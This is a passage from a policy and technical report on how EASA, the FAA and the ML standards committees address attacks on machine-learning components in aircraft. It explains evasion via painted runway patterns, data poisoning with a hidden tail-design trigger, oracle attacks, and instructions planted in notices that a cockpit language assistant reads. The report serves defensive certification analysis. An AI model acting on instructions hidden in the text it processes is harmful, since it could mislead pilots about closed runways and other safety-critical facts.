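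During EASA's consultation, the UK Civil Aviation Authority commented that the term seemed to leave out insiders and compromised accounts, both standard concerns in cybersecurity. EASA did not accept the comment and referred to the FAA group's explanation. That explanation covers compromised accounts, since its examples include using another person's identity or using one's own access rights to gain more privileges. It is less clear about authorised users who misuse their access without exceeding their rights.

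The mechanic who persuades a maintenance assistant to give a prohibited shortcut may not fit either process. The act is deliberate, so it isn't the kind of slip that safety analysts study as human error. But the mechanic wants to finish a job, not harm the aeroplane, and the FAA group said the term was meant to cover malicious attacks.

As an alternative, the UK authority had proposed treating any malicious interaction as unauthorised, whatever the method. This would settle the cases of the labeller and the construction company, but not those of the painted pattern, where the doubt is about the word *electronic*, or the mechanic, who isn't acting maliciously.

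A developer can remove some of the doubt by adding a requirement, without waiting for a new definition. The requirements for conventional equipment state what each input may do, so engineers can tell when somebody has gone beyond them. A requirement such as "Summarise the notices" sets no such limit, because almost any text can appear in a notice. If the developer also requires that the assistant never act on instructions found in a notice, an attacker who gets it to do so has caused something the system definition forbids. The attack would then fall within the rule, though the developer would still have to show that the assistant meets the requirement.

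### Three billion trials

During EASA's consultation, the engine maker Rolls-Royce asked whether it should convert security risks into hazardous events per engine flying hour and keep the threshold of one in a billion, and whether this would work well. EASA referred the company to ED-203A for the criteria. The conversion doesn't work, even though test results for an ML component look like the right kind of evidence because they give the number of errors over a number of inputs.

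Suppose a component fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can rule out with 95% confidence any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. If a component gets through 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. For a rate of one in a billion, testers need about three billion trials without a failure.

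If each trial is an hour of flight, a fleet of a thousand aeroplanes flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to complete three billion trials. Testers could show a network three billion pictures in about five weeks, at 1,000 pictures a second. But the pictures have to be independent samples of the conditions in which the component will work, and successive frames from one landing are almost identical. The testers would also have to convert the failure rate per picture into a failure rate per flight hour.

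### When the attacker picks the input

Even if the component passed all of those three billion trials, the authority would learn only how it handles inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker chooses inputs differently.

An attacker who can make each pixel of a 10,000-pixel grey picture one step lighter, make it one step darker, or leave it alone can produce 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, a number with 4,772 digits. If only one in a trillion of these fools the network, three billion tests on randomly chosen pictures would have a 99.7% chance of missing them all, and the testers could honestly report that the failure rate was probably below one in a billion. Yet the number of pictures that fool the network would still have 4,760 digits, and the attacker needs only one, because the network fails every time it receives that picture.

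An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which small change to each pixel pushes the output furthest in the wrong direction, make those changes and repeat. With this method, a computer may very quickly find a flaw that random testing would almost never find.

A low success rate also protects less than it seems to if the attacker can keep trying. If an attack on a cockpit assistant works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, it is about 95%.

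To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 attempts to one in 1,000, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 100,000. By the same 3/*n* rule, the developer would need about 300,000 test attempts without a success to demonstrate this, and the result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

Real attempts are seldom independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed picture against a vision network with fixed weights. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, but one who has to make each attempt on a real aeroplane may do worse, because somebody might notice and stop them.

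An attacker with a second-hand unit or a good copy of the model avoids the risk of failed attempts by making them on a workbench. The success rate per attempt then mainly determines how long the preparation takes.

### One attack on the whole fleet

Aeroplanes of the same type often carry the same trained model, so an input that fools one will probably fool the others under the same conditions. This breaks the assumption that aircraft fail independently, and the usual measure, average probability of failure per flight hour, doesn't reflect it.

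If each aeroplane in a fleet of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous error on any given day, and the errors are independent, the fleet has about one error every thousand days, almost always on a single aeroplane. If the errors instead have a common cause with the same one-in-a-million chance per day, there are no errors on nearly all days, but when the cause does occur, all 1,000 aeroplanes make the error together. The average number of errors per flight hour is the same in both cases.

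Independence also fails inside a single aeroplane. If two computers run the same network, the painted pattern can mislead both, just as the same altered file could if it were loaded on both. A second network with a different design would help only against pictures that fool one network but not the other. An attacker who knows about both networks can search for a picture that fools both.

Conventional software has this weakness too, because every aeroplane of a type may carry the same programming error. How far an attack spreads also depends on how the attacker delivers it. A pattern beside one runway affects only aeroplanes that approach that runway, while a sentence in a widely distributed notice could reach every crew whose assistant reads it, all on the same day.

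### Rating effort instead of frequency

A security engineer could fairly object that airworthiness security already rates how difficult an attack is instead of how often attacks occur. An applicant who follows EASA's AMC 20-42 does not have to show that attacks succeed less than once in a billion flight hours.

The standards have not always measured this in the same way. In 2016, according to the FAA group, DO-356 still used a likelihood scale based on how many incidents a fleet might suffer, while ED-203 rated the effectiveness of the protection. The likelihood scale distinguished only differences of roughly a hundredfold, such as 10 incidents from 1,000. The group also stressed that the scale was not a prediction, because it accounted only for known factors and trends.

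The group's example was GPS spoofing, in which someone transmits false position signals. An engineer should not rate it as unlikely just because passengers haven't brought spoofing devices aboard before. But the engineer may take credit for several navigation systems that check each other, because those checks are part of the approved design. Likewise, a developer may count on attackers not knowing about a software feature only if measures are in place to keep it secret. A developer who wants credit for the secrecy of a neural network would therefore have to consider what happens if an attacker buys a used unit.

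ED-203 has engineers rate the time, expertise and equipment needed to prepare an attack separately from those needed to perform it, because different people may carry out the two stages, perhaps a long time apart.

Automatic search mostly makes an attack easier to prepare. For the painted pattern, somebody still has to obtain a copy of the network, but a rented computer can then search for a pattern overnight, and a published tool can replace much of the expertise. Performing the attack remains difficult because the attacker needs a suitable piece of ground, has to paint accurately enough, and depends on the light and the aeroplane's angle of approach. An engineer can rate these obstacles much like those of any other attack.

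An assessor has far less to rate when the attack is text planted in a notice. Once a program has found a sentence that works, the attacker may only need to submit a paragraph through a channel they already use.

The security process already uses automatic search in the form of fuzzing, which testers have applied to conventional software for years. When a fuzzer finds a crash, a programmer can usually correct the lines responsible, but retraining a network to handle one misleading picture may leave many others that still mislead it.

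For some conventional protections, engineers can also calculate how much effort an attack would take. Trying every value of a random 128-bit key at a trillion values a second would take about ten billion billion years, so a somewhat faster program would not help an attacker unless they also found a mathematical shortcut. Engineers have no comparable way to calculate how long it would take to find a sentence that misleads a language assistant.

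Timing the best available search program would give testers at most an upper limit on the effort, because ED-203 defines preparation time as the *minimum* an attacker needs. If the program succeeds after 50 hours, the minimum is 50 hours or less. If it fails after 1,000 hours, another program might still succeed in ten minutes.

The FAA group told engineers to allow for growing computer power, and an applicant could go further by assuming that the attacker already has a copy of the model and a good search program. The rating would then count only the remaining obstacles, such as getting access to the channel, waiting for the right moment and avoiding detection. The existing process allows this, because the group expected applicants to negotiate the acceptable level of threat with the authority. The rating would also be less likely to fall sharply when somebody publishes a better tool. For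 the planted notice, however, the model's protection score could be close to zero, and the manufacturer would have to provide the protection elsewhere in the aircraft.

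## What do EASA and EU law ask for against attacks on AI?

EASA's most specific advice on attacks against ML components is in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance, so applicants don't have to follow it. EASA has since drafted specifications for trustworthy AI, but in September 2026 they were still a proposal. The EU's AI Act is binding and has a paragraph on attacks, but that paragraph does not apply directly to aircraft.

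| Document | Legal force | What it contains on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1319 | Adopted; binds a project as part of its certification basis | Protection against deliberate electronic attack, "as necessary" |
| AMC 20-42 | Accepted method; an applicant may propose another | Security risk assessment |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Guidance | Three security objectives for ML, and adversarial test cases |
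| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 (June 2026) | Draft guidance | Security assessment for every AI application, across more kinds of AI |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Draft specifications | EASA's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding law, but not directly for aircraft | Resilience against poisoning, evasion and other attacks |

EASA considers CS 25.1309 and CS 25.1319 still valid for AI-based systems, provided that EASA and the standards bodies add ways of showing compliance. For the first applications, it expects to use special conditions and Certification Review Items, documents that settle particular questions in one certification project. Both can draw on the concept paper, so an objective that is not generally binding may become a condition for one aircraft. EASA also warns that following the paper does not guarantee approval.

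### Three security objectives

The concept paper has three objectives on security:

- **IS-01:** for each AI-based system and its data sets, identify the security risks that affect safety, including threats that arise from the use of ML.
- **IS-02:** document how to mitigate those risks.
- **IS-03:** verify that the mitigations reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

EASA gives an "anticipated" means of compliance, an early suggestion for how to meet the objective, for both IS-01 and IS-02, but only a short explanation and examples for IS-03. For IS-01, it suggests considering evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. In an oracle attack, someone feeds a model carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs to learn how it works. EASA treats this as preparation for more serious attacks, such as evasion or model extraction, and tells applicants not to see it only as theft of intellectual property.

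If the applicant makes the landing guidance network, its engineers might list evasion through a pattern painted beside the runway, poisoning by a subcontractor who mislabels training pictures, and an oracle attack by a buyer who experiments on a second-hand unit.

IS-01 covers data sets as well as the system, so an applicant that lists its suppliers as trusted would find it much harder to leave out the labelling subcontractor, who works directly on the data set.

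In objective EXP-04, EASA also asks for a system that can indicate how confident it is in its output. This helps pilots, but it can also make an oracle attack easier. If a small change to a picture lowers the network's confidence from 97% to 96%, the attacker knows that the change brought the picture closer to misleading the network, and keeps it. Without the confidence figure, the attacker would see the same runway reported before and after the change and would learn much less. The developer could show pilots only a coarse warning, but an attacker who opens the unit may still be able to read the exact figure.

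For IS-02, EASA points applicants to a December 2021 report on securing ML algorithms by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report lists ML-specific security controls, and EASA notes that some of them match work the developer must already do to show that training went properly. For example, two people could label each picture independently, which would catch honest mistakes and make it harder for one dishonest labeller to slip in wrong labels.

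Controls that developers already use for quality may be weaker against an attacker. If two labellers each mislabel a random 1% of pictures, both will be wrong about the same picture only about once in 10,000. But if they work for the same subcontractor and agree to hide aircraft with a certain tail design, the second label adds no protection against them. The engineers therefore have to reassess each control against an attacker before they count it under IS-02.

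### Checking that a protection works

For IS-03, EASA mentions STRIP, a technique designed for image classifiers, as a way to check for poisoning before a model enters service. A tester blends a picture with many unrelated pictures, one at a time, and compares the model's outputs. The outputs vary for an ordinary picture because each blend hides some things and adds others, but they hardly change if the picture contains a trigger that a poisoner has trained the model to respond to.

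With the traffic detector, a picture showing the special tail might produce "empty sky" in nearly every blend, even when the other picture contains an aeroplane, which would be a strong warning. But if nobody knows about the tail design and no test picture includes it, STRIP will miss the attack, as the ordinary accuracy tests did. STRIP is better suited to checking pictures as they arrive in service, when the trigger may appear.

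EASA says that security for ML is still being studied and that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases. It also expects protection for ML to weaken faster than protection for standard aviation technology. It therefore wants systems with ML components to be resilient, and to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

This makes IS-03 difficult but not impossible to meet. The applicant has to reduce the risks it identified to a level acceptable for that aircraft, and doesn't need a protection that works everywhere. A landing guidance network might meet that standard if the aeroplane compares its output with two other navigation sources and abandons the approach when they disagree. The applicant would then have to show that the comparison catches an incorrect runway position in time, which is easier to test than the network's response to every possible pattern.

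EASA's concept paper describes an additional layer of protection, "AI safety risk mitigation", for applicants who cannot fully meet the objectives on training or explanation. However, EASA does not intend this layer to make up for gaps in the security assessment. The comparison with other navigation sources can still serve as a mitigation under IS-02, but the applicant has to state which attack it addresses and verify it under IS-03.

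### Adversarial test cases

The most direct request for attack testing is in the paper's part on learning assurance, EASA's name for the evidence that a developer trained and tested a model properly. Under objective LM-13, the applicant verifies that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which the component is meant to work. EASA suggests testing the model with unusual cases inside the ODD, such as snow or fog, and with cases outside it.

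EASA also suggests "adversarial" test cases, which it defines as cases "not based on the requirements" that may still affect the component's behaviour. Such testing is close to refutation testing in the airworthiness security process.

The adversarial cases are necessary because an attack can occur in good conditions. Someone may paint the pattern beside a dry runway that the aeroplane approaches at noon in clear weather. Every condition the ODD describes would be normal, so more tests in snow and fog would not reveal the problem.

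EASA suggests that formal methods could find adversarial cases, and mentions mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). This is a general mathematical method for problems in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. It suits networks whose units leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If *a* is the input to such a unit, its output is *z* = max(0, *a*). Suppose *a* must lie between a negative number *L* and a positive number *U*. The unit is then equivalent to four inequalities with a switch *b* that is either 0 or 1:

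*z* ≥ *a*,  *z* ≥ 0,  *z* ≤ *a* − *L*(1 − *b*),  *z* ≤ *Ub*

The inequalities force *z* to equal *a* if *b* is 1 and to be zero if *b* is 0. An engineer writes these inequalities for every unit, adds a limit on how much each pixel may change, and uses a solver to search for a picture within that limit that produces a wrong answer. If the solver finishes, it has either found such a picture or proved that none exists.

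That would be much stronger evidence than a test that found no attack. But the number of possible switch settings doubles with every unit, so 50 units have 2⁵⁰ settings, or about a million billion. Solvers can rule out most of them without trying each one, but checking a large network may still take far too long.

EASA also notes that formal methods currently seem limited to local evaluations. Here, the solver's proof covers only small changes to one picture, so the next frame from the same landing needs its own proof. The limit on changes also has to match the attack. A proof that the network withstands changes of up to two brightness steps per pixel would not cover a painted pattern, which changes relatively few pixels by a large amount.

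When testers find adversarial cases, EASA suggests adding them to the data and retraining the network. This should make the network more robust, but it changes the weights, so the testers have to search again. They also need new cases, because EASA asks applicants to keep test data separate from training data, and an image used in training can't serve as independent evidence that the network resists attack.

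The concept paper is less clear about testing the version that will fly. After training, developers often convert the network to run on a small aircraft computer, for instance by rounding its weights. EASA suggests testing the trained model with adversarial cases under LM-13. Its suggestions for testing the converted model, under objective IMP-10, include unusual conditions and cases outside the ODD but do not mention adversarial cases.

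Rounding may change the output for very few ordinary pictures and still help an attacker, who looks for exactly those few. Another objective, IMP-06, partly addresses this by requiring the applicant to verify that conversion has not harmed the model's defined properties. If those properties include resistance to a certain attack, the applicant has to check that resistance again after conversion, but it may not have to if it lists only accuracy.

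### How strict are the objectives?

The effort EASA expects varies by component. It grades most objectives in the concept paper by design assurance level, the scale that DO-178C uses for software. Part D.3 has a separate grading for the three security objectives, which applies in fields of aviation that use security assurance levels (SALs), such as aircraft certification.

EASA applies one of three rules to each objective at each SAL from 1 to 3. Under the first, the applicant must meet the objective with independence, which normally means that someone other than the developer checks the work. Under the second, the applicant must meet the objective, but independence is not required. Under the third, the applicant can negotiate with the authority over how to meet the objective.

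The separate grading makes sense because a component may need more rigour as a security measure than it would as an ordinary piece of software. Suppose a developer adds a small model that screens notices for hidden instructions before a cockpit assistant reads them. If this model breaks down by accident, the assistant could refuse to summarise notices, and the pilots would read them in full. But if an attacker gets past it, the pilots might not learn that a runway is closed.

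But EASA lists LM-13 with the training objectives, not in D.3, and grades those objectives by design assurance level. The adversarial tests for the screening model could therefore be less strict than the model's role in security warrants. The applicant could prevent this by also using the tests as evidence for IS-03, and the authority could require that when it agrees the plan.

### Models from outside suppliers

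Issue 2 also covers developers who build on an open-source or commercial model that somebody else trained. The developer has to assess the effect of reusing the model, check that its functions suit the new job, and analyse any functions the aircraft will not use. For commercial models, EASA also asks the developer to prepare to deactivate those unused functions (objective RU-03).

With conventional software, a programmer can often remove an unused function or block calls to it. This is harder with a neural network because its functions share the same weights. Suppose a company buys a model that recognises thousands of objects and uses it only to find runways. It can hide the other outputs, but the weights that produced them remain and may still influence where the network places the runway. If somebody poisoned the original model, the developer may not know which function to deactivate.

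### What Proposed Issue 3 changes

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for consultation on 3 June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. It also covers Level 3 AI, the most autonomous kind. EASA's announcement presents these as the main additions and describes no new security objectives.

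According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, every application must go through the whole trustworthiness analysis, including a security assessment, however minor its job. Other requirements become lighter as the consequences of failure become less severe.

The same post says that Issue 3 includes large language models. Issue 2 listed them in EASA's wider AI plans as hybrid AI, which combines different techniques, but covered only machine learning, including deep learning. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, still gave language models as an example of hybrid AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 3 allows some use of off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their tasks can be and careful evaluation of their performance.

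Neither EASA's announcement nor the post mentions prompt injection, and the attacks named in Issue 2 don't cover it well. ENISA's report dates from 2021, before the term "prompt injection" came into use in 2022. EASA describes evasion in terms of small perturbations to the input that cause large changes in the output. An engineer could call a sentence planted in a notice an evasion attack, because it is an input crafted to produce a wrong output, but it need not be a small change. It may be an ordinary instruction that the model interprets correctly and should have ignored.

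IS-01 itself is broad enough to cover this attack, since it applies to threats specific to AI and is not limited to the three examples. Under DA-02, another objective in Issue 2, applicants should set security requirements for the ML component. The maker of the cockpit assistant could include a requirement that the assistant must not act on instructions found in a notice.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 3 also proposes letting EASA lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that clearly improves safety overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A traffic detector might qualify if it helps pilots avoid more collisions than its mistakes cause. That comparison normally assumes accidental errors, so it would be a poor reason to reduce attack testing. An attacker might make the detector miss one particular aircraft, whatever its average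 benefit.

### The draft rules

EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls them the first comprehensive attempt at a regulatory framework for AI across aviation. The consultation was open for three months to people from both manned and unmanned aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

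EASA says the NPA contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section sets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The specifications therefore also have to address resistance to attack.

Unmanned Airspace reports that this first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later. Supervised learning uses training examples that come with the right answers, as with labelled pictures of runways, and unsupervised learning uses examples without them. The proposal would therefore cover the landing guidance network but not yet a cockpit assistant built on a language model. The concept paper goes further than the draft rules on generative AI, so the maker of such an assistant has draft guidance but no draft specifications.

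The NPA is part of rulemaking task RMT.0742, which EASA divided into two steps. In the first, it writes common material on AI for the whole of aviation. In the second, it works out what else is needed in each field, such as aircraft design, air traffic management or maintenance. Under the task's terms of reference, EASA may amend the rules on airports, drone traffic services and organisations' information security (Part-IS), among others, as well as all related certification specifications.

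The second step would have to turn a general demand for resistance to attack into requirements that are usable in a particular field. A security specification for all of aviation can require protection against evasion, but it can't easily define how far a landing system may misplace a runway or how an air traffic controller should respond when a prediction tool gives strange results.



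## What do the FAA and the industry standards committees ask for?

The FAA's published plan for AI has nothing comparable to EASA's three security objectives for ML. The agency handles AI in one programme and electronic attack in another, and the industry standards committees divide their work in much the same way. Neither area of work usually covers attacks that are possible only because a component learned from data, such as poisoning.

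### The FAA's AI roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, whose first version dates from July 2024, explains how the agency intends to approve AI in aircraft. It is a plan and not a rule, so applicants don't have to comply with it. It has seven principles:

- Work within the existing aviation system, and keep its rules and methods unless they prove inadequate.
- Concentrate on safety, and leave the wider social effects of AI to others.
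- Avoid personification. AI is an algorithm or a computer, and its designer is responsible for what it does.
- Distinguish learned AI from learning AI.
- Introduce AI in steps, and revise the methods with experience.
- Gain that experience in lower-risk applications first.
- Use industry consensus standards where they are suitable.

The FAA expects its existing rules on aircraft equipment to be adequate for learned AI. Whatever the technology, these rules require equipment to do its job and the manufacturer to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. But the FAA accepts that the methods for showing compliance with them are inadequate, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements.

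The FAA and NASA are exploring an alternative in which the developer argues for three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means, roughly, that anything the component does beyond its intended function causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI and wants research into the unexpected behaviour of learned systems. It does not discuss attacks in this context, although they would fit naturally, because a secret function that a poisoner has trained into a network would be a clear failure of innocuity. Security appears only in passing, for instance in the title of a presidential order on AI and in a remark that general AI research covers both safety and security.

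### Learned and learning systems

A learned system finishes its training before it enters service and stays fixed in flight. The FAA would assess it as part of the design, and again whenever the developer releases a new version. A learning system keeps changing as it operates, so nobody can approve each version in advance, and the assurance would have to cover the learning process. The FAA gave learning systems a lower priority and expected them to remain a research topic for more than three years. For learned systems in highly critical roles, it thought internationally agreed methods might be possible in three to five years.

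Freezing the model also stops attackers from manipulating what it learns in flight. Otherwise, somebody could repeatedly fly a drone with a misleading shape past a traffic detector until it learned to ignore that shape. But the FAA lets developers record data in service and train the next version on it, so pictures of the drone could still end up in the training set.

Fixed weights offer less protection for a language model. A cockpit assistant with fixed weights would still count as learned AI, but it reads new text on every flight, and an instruction hidden in a notice can change what it does.

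The FAA's plan to start with lower-risk applications is a good way to learn about accidental errors, because a network in a minor role operates in the same rain and glare as one in a critical role. Engineers would learn much less about attacks, because few people would bother to attack a system that only suggests a cruising altitude. After ten years without an attack on that system, engineers would still know very little about how attackers would treat a network that lands the aeroplane.

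### Approval one project at a time

The FAA has no general guidance on machine learning, so it settles the details for each project in an issue paper, which records how the agency and the applicant resolve a particular question. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes one such project at Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins used a small neural network to recommend the best cruising level to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company deliberately chose a function at design assurance level D that leaves the decision to the pilot.

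Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operational design domain (ODD), and its training data and process. The FAA then approved an issue paper with an agreed means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention any evidence about attacks. That may be reasonable for this function, since an attacker who corrupted the advice would probably do little more than waste some fuel.

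The FAA plans to generalise from such projects, though. Its roadmap scheduled position papers for early 2026 that would turn the experience from several issue papers into stable policy for particular uses of ML, with advisory circulars to follow at an unspecified date. If every early project is too minor to need attack testing, the FAA will have no experience with attacks to generalise from. The roadmap also scheduled a draft policy statement and a draft memo for late 2024. The statement would ask applicants to tell the FAA early about any use of AI, and the memo would list points for them to discuss with the agency.

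Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, in meetings with industry, has described six characteristics of a trained model: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and data completeness. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for these and show that the deployed system meets them.

Sensitivity is the closest of the six to resistance to attack. It is how much the output changes when the input changes, and it depends heavily on whether the input change is random or chosen by an attacker. Suppose a network estimates a runway's position from 10,000 pixels, and making any one pixel a step lighter or darker moves the estimate 1 centimetre left or right. If every pixel changes by one step at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the estimate typically moves by about √10,000 × 1 cm, or 1 metre. If an attacker chooses the direction for each pixel, all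 the effects add up, and the estimate moves by 100 metres. An applicant who measured sensitivity only with random noise would report 1 metre and miss the larger error. A real network is not this simple, but the difference between random and chosen changes is similar in kind.

The FAA's definition of behaviour is also poorly suited to attacks. It treats a model's output as intended behaviour when the input is inside the ODD and as unintended behaviour when the input is outside. A painted pattern can mislead a network while all conditions are inside the ODD, so the wrong runway position would count as intended behaviour with a large error. The applicant could exclude such patterns from the ODD, but that would not stop an attacker from using them.

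### The cybersecurity rule

The FAA says in its proposed rule *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (August 2024) that it has applied special conditions on cybersecurity to every new large aeroplane since the Boeing 787. These generally require the applicant to keep out unauthorised users, prevent harmful changes to the systems needed for safe flight, and set up procedures to maintain the protection. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American aerospace manufacturers, says in *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) that until a general rule exists, the FAA works under policy statement PS-AIR-21.16-02, with special conditions that match EASA's CS 25.1319.

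The proposal would turn these conditions into a general rule, § 25.1319, with similar provisions for engines and propellers. Applicants would have to assess and mitigate the risks much as they do under CS 25.1319, and the FAA would decide whether they had done enough. The agency expects little change in practice because the requirements would be substantially the same. The main benefit is that applicants would no longer have to wait for the FAA to write special conditions for each project.

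The FAA explains the need for the rule in terms of connected networks and does not mention machine learning. Its examples of sources of vulnerability include loadable software, maintenance laptops, USB devices, satellite links and digital GPS data, but not cameras or microphones. The proposal also uses the older definition of intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI), which does not list "forged data". This makes it a little harder to argue that the rule covers a false clearance or a fake notice.

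The proposal does not cover small aeroplanes and helicopters, because the FAA considers their existing rules sufficient. The roadmap encourages companies to try AI in lower-risk aviation first, so some of the earliest ML components may fly on aircraft outside the proposed rule.

The FAA has missed its target date for the final rule. According to the minutes of a December 2025 joint meeting of the RTCA and EUROCAE security committees (RTCA, 2026), the FAA planned to bring the rule into force late in the first quarter of 2026, after a government shutdown delayed it. But on 16 July 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still described the rule as a proposal in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026). The FAA published another proposal in June 2026 to turn frequently used special conditions into general rules, but the changes that Ryan (2026) lists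 in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* concern things like cabin interiors and propeller controls, not cybersecurity.

According to the RTCA minutes, Canada intends to add the rule to its own airworthiness manual, perhaps within six months of publication. Brazil will keep using special conditions and consider adopting the rule once it is in force.

An advisory circular, AC 20-200, will accompany the rule. The FAA (2025) reported that it had already accepted DO-356A as a method of compliance with the special conditions, using issue papers for individual applicants. It intended to use DO-356A in the circular too, so an applicant with an ML component would follow much the same security standard before and after the rule takes effect.

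### What GAO found

GAO compared the FAA's certification process with seven key practices for reducing cybersecurity risk. In order, these are to define the system, determine how much security it needs, choose the security measures, implement them, assess whether they work, document the result and decide whether to approve the system, and keep monitoring it. GAO found that the special conditions align with all seven, and that the proposed rule would too if the FAA adopts it unchanged.

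This is a weaker endorsement than it may seem. GAO compiled the seven practices from guidance by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ASTM's standard for aircraft systems and RTCA's airworthiness security standard. The FAA already accepts the last two from applicants, so it would be surprising if its process did not fit them. The practices are also very general. For example, "Assess whether the measures work" applies to both neural networks and passwords, but it does not specify how to test a neural network.

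GAO made five recommendations, four of them to the FAA. They concern the agency's budget reporting, the security of its own networks and the monitoring of its cybersecurity strategy, and none would change aircraft certification. GAO also said there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics.

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which GAO summarises, could matter more for ML. It requires the FAA to revise its certification rules so that software-based equipment is regularly screened for signs of compromise. Part of this is easy for a network with fixed weights, because a computer can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the approved version's. A mismatch would reveal that somebody had changed the weights after approval. The check would miss training data poisoned before approval, because the fingerprints would still match. The act also requires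 the FAA to convene a committee to recommend cybersecurity standards for civil aircraft, and that committee could take up data poisoning.

In September 2026, GAO published a second report, also called *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), on communications. GAO found that weaknesses in authentication and encryption could let attackers intercept or fake the text messages that pilots exchange with the ground, for example by sending a fraudulent message cancelling a clearance. A cockpit assistant that reads these messages would be exposed to the same forgeries.

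### The joint standard for machine learning

Industry itself is writing the detailed method for developing ML components. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards body, have worked on the subject since 2019 through a joint committee made up of EUROCAE's WG-114 and SAE's G-34. Their draft standard is ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the scope of the standard's first issue. It will cover equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic management. Models must be trained by supervised learning and must not change in service. On aircraft, the standard goes up to design assurance level C, which excludes components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. A language model built by the usual methods would probably not qualify either, because its training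 goes beyond supervised learning.

The standard adds a stage between designing the system and writing ordinary software. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers first set requirements for the ML part, then collect and check the data, train the model and verify it. They then implement the model as software or hardware under existing standards such as DO-178C. They must also show that the implemented model performs as it did after training, which they can check only once they have integrated it into the wider system or software.

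According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA was mainly concerned that the draft would be late for the agency's own rulemaking, while the FAA objected that it concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the finished model. The FAA has a good point about security, because a developer can follow every step of a careful process and still produce a network that an attacker can mislead. The most direct way to find out whether a network can be misled is to attack the finished version.

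The draft has fallen behind schedule. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### The objection about attacks

In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association complained that the G-34 and WG-114 committees were working on protection against unintentional errors but not deliberate attacks. It called on them to cover attacks in the first issue of their standard. It warned that otherwise applicants might be unable to show that their systems were secure, and authorities could not certify them.

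The association accepted that DO-326A and DO-356A could help to secure the software that runs a model on an aircraft. Its concern was the training data and the environment in which developers build the model, which those standards do not adequately protect. It named four threats that the existing guidance misses:

- data poisoning
- introducing a bias into the model's output
- extracting a deployed model in order to study it and influence future training
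- bypassing a model by creating conditions in which the system does not use it at all, for instance by dazzling a camera so that the aeroplane switches the network off

The list does not include evasion in the usual sense, where a crafted input makes a normally running model give a wrong answer. For attacks on language models, the association referred readers to outside sources such as a list of ten major risks from the security organisation OWASP.

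The people who objected know the security standards well. Two members of the association's working group, one from GE Aerospace and one from Honeywell, also attended the December 2025 meeting of the RTCA and EUROCAE security committees.

The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 will not do what the association asked. The committee's August 2025 presentation lists information security as out of scope. WG-114 had approved a subgroup on the subject that July, 17 months after the complaint. The subgroup planned to analyse the gaps and produce guidance, but was still writing its charter. EUROCAE now lists a separate report on information security concerns for AI-based systems, also due on 31 December 2026.

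The presentation does not mention the association's paper, but it includes a general defence of the narrow scope, which is that the standard fills one gap and leaves aviation's other standards unchanged. DO-178C is a precedent for this approach. It has no security objectives, and manufacturers have managed because DO-356A provides them. The committee could reasonably argue that security experts should write the security guidance for ML too, and that adding it now would delay a standard that is already late.

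That argument would be stronger if the security committees were writing such guidance. At their December 2025 meeting, four subgroups reported on security events, protection in service, organisations' security management and explanatory material for DO-356A, but none reported any work on ML. EASA also told the meeting that guidance on commercial off-the-shelf products was critical because applicants were taking very different approaches. A developer who builds on a commercial pre-trained model would need that guidance, but the committees did not set up a team to write it.

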